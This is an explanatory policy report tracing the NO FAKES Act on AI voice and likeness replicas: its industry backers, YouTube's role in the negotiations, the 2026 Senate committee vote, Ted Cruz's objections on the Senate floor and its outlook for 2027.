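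Singers would gain some bargaining power over Warner, because the bill forbids them to transfer the right during their lifetimes. Other musicians would gain less, because the bill covers voices and visual likenesses. It would not help a session guitarist whose playing was used to train a model. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued Warner and Universal, alleging that they had licensed recordings to two AI companies without paying the musicians who played on them, according to Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*. Kyncl's promise that artists and songwriters will "share in every dollar that's earned" depends on Warner's contracts, whether or not the bill passes.

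Kyncl's strongest case for protecting people outside the entertainment business is still his 2024 testimony, in which he wrote that "everyone is vulnerable" and cited non-consensual pornography, the impersonation of politicians, and fraud. The bill would give a teacher whose students post a fake video of her the same right as a Warner star to send a notice. She could do so without a lawyer, and Warner's profit motive would not make her notice less useful.

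But a licensing market doesn't help the teacher. She wants the video removed quickly, and the bill sets no fixed deadline for platforms. If a student uploads a slightly altered copy, she must find it and complain again, whereas Warner employs people to do this for its artists. The bill would help even less against a phone scammer who clones a relative's voice, because the call never appears on a platform that could remove it.

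Anyone could use the bill's takedown procedure against a fake that humiliates them, so EFF went too far in arguing that the bill fails to target the "real privacy harms" of AI replicas. Still, people without a record label to help them depend most on how quickly fakes are removed and how altered copies are treated, and Kyncl addressed neither in his three endorsements or his remarks to investors.

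## Who backed the bill and how far it got

Kyncl was one of the bill's many supporters. When the senators introduced it in 2024, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office listed 15 companies and organizations that endorsed it (*Blackburn, Coons, Klobuchar, Tillis Introduce Bill to Protect Individuals' Voices and Likenesses*, 2024). By June 2026, the office listed 38 (*Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes Passes*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill that month without dissent, but Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, has since blocked it twice on the Senate floor.

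### What the early supporters wanted and got

The three major record companies and the RIAA were on the 2024 list. Mitch Glazier, the RIAA's head, explained why they backed the bill at a subcommittee hearing on May 21, 2025. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), he called the issue "fairly existential" because the whole industry depends on artists' real voices and images. He also said the bill would create the conditions for legitimate licensing, much as Kyncl had told investors two weeks earlier.

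Labels also gained the power to send notices for their artists. Glazier praised the stay-down duty because artists would not have to keep complaining about the same material, but it would spare them only from complaining about identical copies.

The bill bans lifetime transfers of the right, which gives performers more protection against labels and studios than their union, SAG-AFTRA, had asked for. The union lost the argument over counter-notices in 2026 but still endorsed the bill. Roll Call reported that more than 16,000 people had signed the union's open letter supporting the bill.

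The Motion Picture Association also endorsed the bill in 2024 and got exceptions that suit films like *Forrest Gump*.

OpenAI and IBM were the least expected supporters on the first list, since the bill regulates AI products. But they stood to gain a single national rule, and the bill does not regulate AI training. The bill became more favorable to AI developers in 2025, when the sponsors dropped liability for merely producing a replica and covered only a narrow class of cloning tools.

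Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, told the senators that his organization had tested six voice-cloning services that are easy to find online. Four had no reasonable technical way to check that the person being cloned had agreed, and customers only had to click a box saying so. The bill's rule on tools would probably not cover most of these companies, because their services will clone anybody. Brookman wanted stricter duties for developers whose tools are likely to be abused.

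Groups that campaign against sexual exploitation later joined the bill's backers. Christen Price of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation told the hearing that 98 percent of deepfake videos were pornographic and that 99 percent of the people targeted were women. Two days earlier, President Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint.

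Coons asked Price why the NO FAKES Act was still necessary. She answered that it would let victims bring their own lawsuits, and that several kinds of liability deter people better than one. The right to sue would help her clients, but it is most of what they would gain, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act already sets a firm deadline for removal and the NO FAKES Act does not.

The bill's endorsers did not necessarily trust each other. The American Federation of Musicians was on the June 2026 list the same month it sued two other endorsers, Warner and Universal, over AI licensing.

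### Why YouTube came to the table

YouTube did not endorse the bill in 2024. Senator Amy Klobuchar's office included it in the list of endorsers published with the April 2025 bill, which had a narrower takedown duty and a cap on damages. Coons said at the May hearing that the new draft came from "stakeholders negotiating in good faith" and that YouTube had joined the talks intending to reach agreement. Neither he nor YouTube's witness said who had asked for which change. The narrower duty was plausibly one of the concessions made to win YouTube's support.

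Coons asked Suzana Carlos, YouTube's head of music policy, why the company had negotiated when it could have made the bill much harder to pass. She said that digital replicas can harm the creators who publish on YouTube, and that the bill would let those creators remove fakes from other platforms too. In her opening statement, she had given a more commercial reason, that one federal law would replace a "patchwork of inconsistent legal frameworks" and "streamline global operations for platforms like ours".

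The bill would also require little new from YouTube. Carlos said that since a change to YouTube's privacy policy the year before, anyone could ask the company to remove an unauthorized copy of their voice or likeness. Staff reviewed requests individually. She said the bill "smartly mirrored" this process, and that notices mattered because they let YouTube know which replicas were unauthorized.

Blackburn asked how long removal took after a notice, and Carlos said YouTube acted as soon as possible. When Blackburn pressed her on whether that meant hours or days, Carlos said she did not have the number to hand and offered to send it later. The gap in her testimony matters because the bill sets no fixed deadline, so a court would want to know how fast a platform normally works. If YouTube, with years of experience and an existing process, did not give a time, a complainant will find it hard to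 prove that a smaller site was too slow.

Carlos also described YouTube's pilot of a system it called likeness ID, which scans participants' faces and voices and looks for matches across the platform. This resembles the stronger version of Content ID that Kyncl had asked for in 2024, but YouTube was building it voluntarily and the bill does not require it. According to Carlos, rights holders choose to earn money from over 90 percent of Content ID matches. That gives some support to Kyncl's idea that many detected voice clones might stay online and earn money for the singer, though people may well be more protective of their voices than of their recordings.

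Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was more critical of YouTube, citing a *Forbes* report that it had promoted more than 100 videos showcasing deepfake pornography, including tutorials on making it. Carlos said YouTube's policies prohibited such content but that the subject was outside her expertise. When Hawley asked whether Google trained AI on music that artists uploaded, she said YouTube shared data "in accordance with our agreements". The bill YouTube was backing did not include the consent requirement for training that Kyncl had wanted from Congress.

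No public evidence shows that Kyncl helped persuade YouTube to support the bill, though his years at the company would make him an obvious go-between. Nobody mentioned him at the hearing, and Coons credited YouTube's own willingness to negotiate.

### The platforms that did and didn't follow

Coons argued that if Google could handle the bill's obligations, so could the other platforms. His argument is persuasive for the stay-down duty, because matching identical files takes little computing power, but less persuasive for judging whether a video is satire or news, which takes trained staff that a small site may not have.

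He also asked Carlos what he should tell "the Metas or TikToks of the world". She suggested pointing them to the bill's exceptions for parody, satire and news. TikTok endorsed the revised bill a year later, praising its "clear, federal standard" in a post quoted by Roll Call. Meta was still not on the sponsors' list in June 2026.

Carlos gave much the same answer when Coons raised the fear that platforms would remove lawful speech to avoid being sued. His answer did not address critics' doubt that platforms will risk applying the exceptions. Ramsey had made that argument in 2024, but no witness made it at this hearing.

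NetChoice also disputed that the bill would create the single national rule that YouTube and TikTok wanted. The sponsors' descriptions of the bill give this complaint some weight. In 2024 they said it would "largely preempt" (mostly override) state laws on digital replicas. In June 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office said it would preempt "future state laws". If older laws such as Tennessee's survive, platforms will still have to follow several sets of rules.

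### From the first bill to the committee vote

The 2024 bill lapsed in January 2025 when that Congress ended. The sponsors introduced a new version in April and held the hearing six weeks later. Blackburn wanted the bill to reach the president that year, and Tech Policy Press' *Senate Holds Hearing on AI Deepfakes and the NO FAKES Act* reported that senators would push to get it out of committee. The committee does not seem to have voted on that version.

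On May 20, 2026, the sponsors introduced a revised bill, S. 4591. They added the counter-notice and an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions, and made what they called technical fixes for music streaming services. The law firm Manatt thought this version might have the best chance yet of becoming law.

Political conditions had improved. Sixteen senators sponsored the bill, eight from each party, and eleven of them were on the 22-member Judiciary Committee at the time of the 2025 hearing.

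The White House had also recommended a federal law on digital replicas in its 2026 legislative framework for AI. RIAA's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* quoted the recommendation, which called for "clear exceptions for parody, satire, news reporting" and other protected works. The White House added that Congress should prevent people from abusing such a law "to stifle free speech online". This helped the sponsors, but it endorsed a type of law rather than their bill, and critics could still argue that the bill did not protect speech well enough.

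The committee approved the bill on June 18. *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act* (Manfredi, 2026) describes the decision as a unanimous voice vote. A voice vote does not record how each senator voted, and it allowed several members to let the bill through while asking for changes. Republicans Mike Lee, Eric Schmitt and Cruz and Democrat Alex Padilla voiced concerns. Lee warned that the bill might "inadvertently chill free speech". Padilla thought it had improved substantially but said its duties still needed to be better tailored to streaming services, video game developers and platforms of different sizes.

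The committee also adopted an amendment that, among other things, set out how to register rights in the voice or likeness of someone who died in the ten years before the bill becomes law. Six days later, according to the Free Speech Coalition, the bill went on the Senate's calendar, which made it available for a floor vote.

### Cruz's two objections

A place on the calendar does not guarantee a vote. The majority leader largely controls the schedule, and a contested bill can take days of debate and usually needs 60 votes to proceed. On September 30, Blackburn tried to avoid this by asking for unanimous consent, which lets a bill pass without a recorded vote if no senator objects.

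Cruz objected on the Senate floor. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which drew on *Politico*'s reporting, he argued that the bill was not ready. He questioned whether it might apply to the AI-generated images and videos that Trump shares on social media, or to satire from sites like *The Onion*. Blackburn replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and was aimed at online scams. Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz told Blackburn he was happy to work with her but was objecting "at least as of now".

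The *Onion* example is weak as a claim about who would lose in court, because the bill expressly exempts satire and parody. Trump's posts are harder to judge as a group. An absurd video mocking an opponent would probably qualify as satire, while a realistic clip of the opponent saying something he never said might not. Cruz's argument about removal is stronger, because the opponent could send a notice in either case, and the platform would have to decide whether to risk damages by leaving the video up.

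Cruz had other reasons to resist. Blackburn had been negotiating with the White House over a larger package that would combine the NO FAKES Act with child safety rules and limits on state AI laws. According to Raw Story, Cruz told Trump in the Oval Office that the package had no realistic chance of passing the Senate. Cruz and Blackburn had been at odds since 2025, when a deal to block state AI regulation for five years collapsed.

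It is hard to know how much the feud mattered. Cruz had raised concerns about the bill in committee before he raised them on the floor. He had also co-written the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which has its own notice-and-takedown rule, but that law covers intimate images and is much less likely to affect political satire.

Cruz objected to unanimous consent again on November 17, once more citing satire and political speech.

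The sponsors could get around one senator if the majority leader gave the bill floor time, but broad support does not guarantee floor time. Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act had 73 co-sponsors in the 100-member Senate in June 2026 and had still not reached the floor.

### What happens in January 2027

By early December 2026 neither chamber had passed the bill. Representatives María Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, and Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, had introduced the House version, H.R. 8915, in May. No House committee appears to have voted on it. Even if Cruz withdrew his objection, the House would have to act before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

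Both bills lapse on that date. Supporters would then have to introduce a new bill and take it through committee again, and the June vote would have no formal effect. They could reuse the negotiated text, which would save a good deal of time.

Three of the bill's four original Senate sponsors are leaving the Senate. Blackburn and Klobuchar were elected governors of Tennessee and Minnesota (Skinner, 2026, *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit*), and Tillis did not run for re-election. The fourth, Coons, won another six-year term (Byrne, 2026, *Sen. Coons wins easy reelection, securing another 6 years in U.S. Senate*). In the House, Salazar kept her seat after a recount (CBS News, 2026, *GOP Rep. Maria Elvira Salazar wins race for Florida's 27th Congressional District*).

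Coons will need a new Republican partner, and several of the bill's co-sponsors are plausible, including Katie Britt of Alabama. Blackburn will be harder to replace as a negotiator because she handled the talks with the White House. Cruz's term runs until January 2031, so the next version will probably need either his agreement or a full floor vote.
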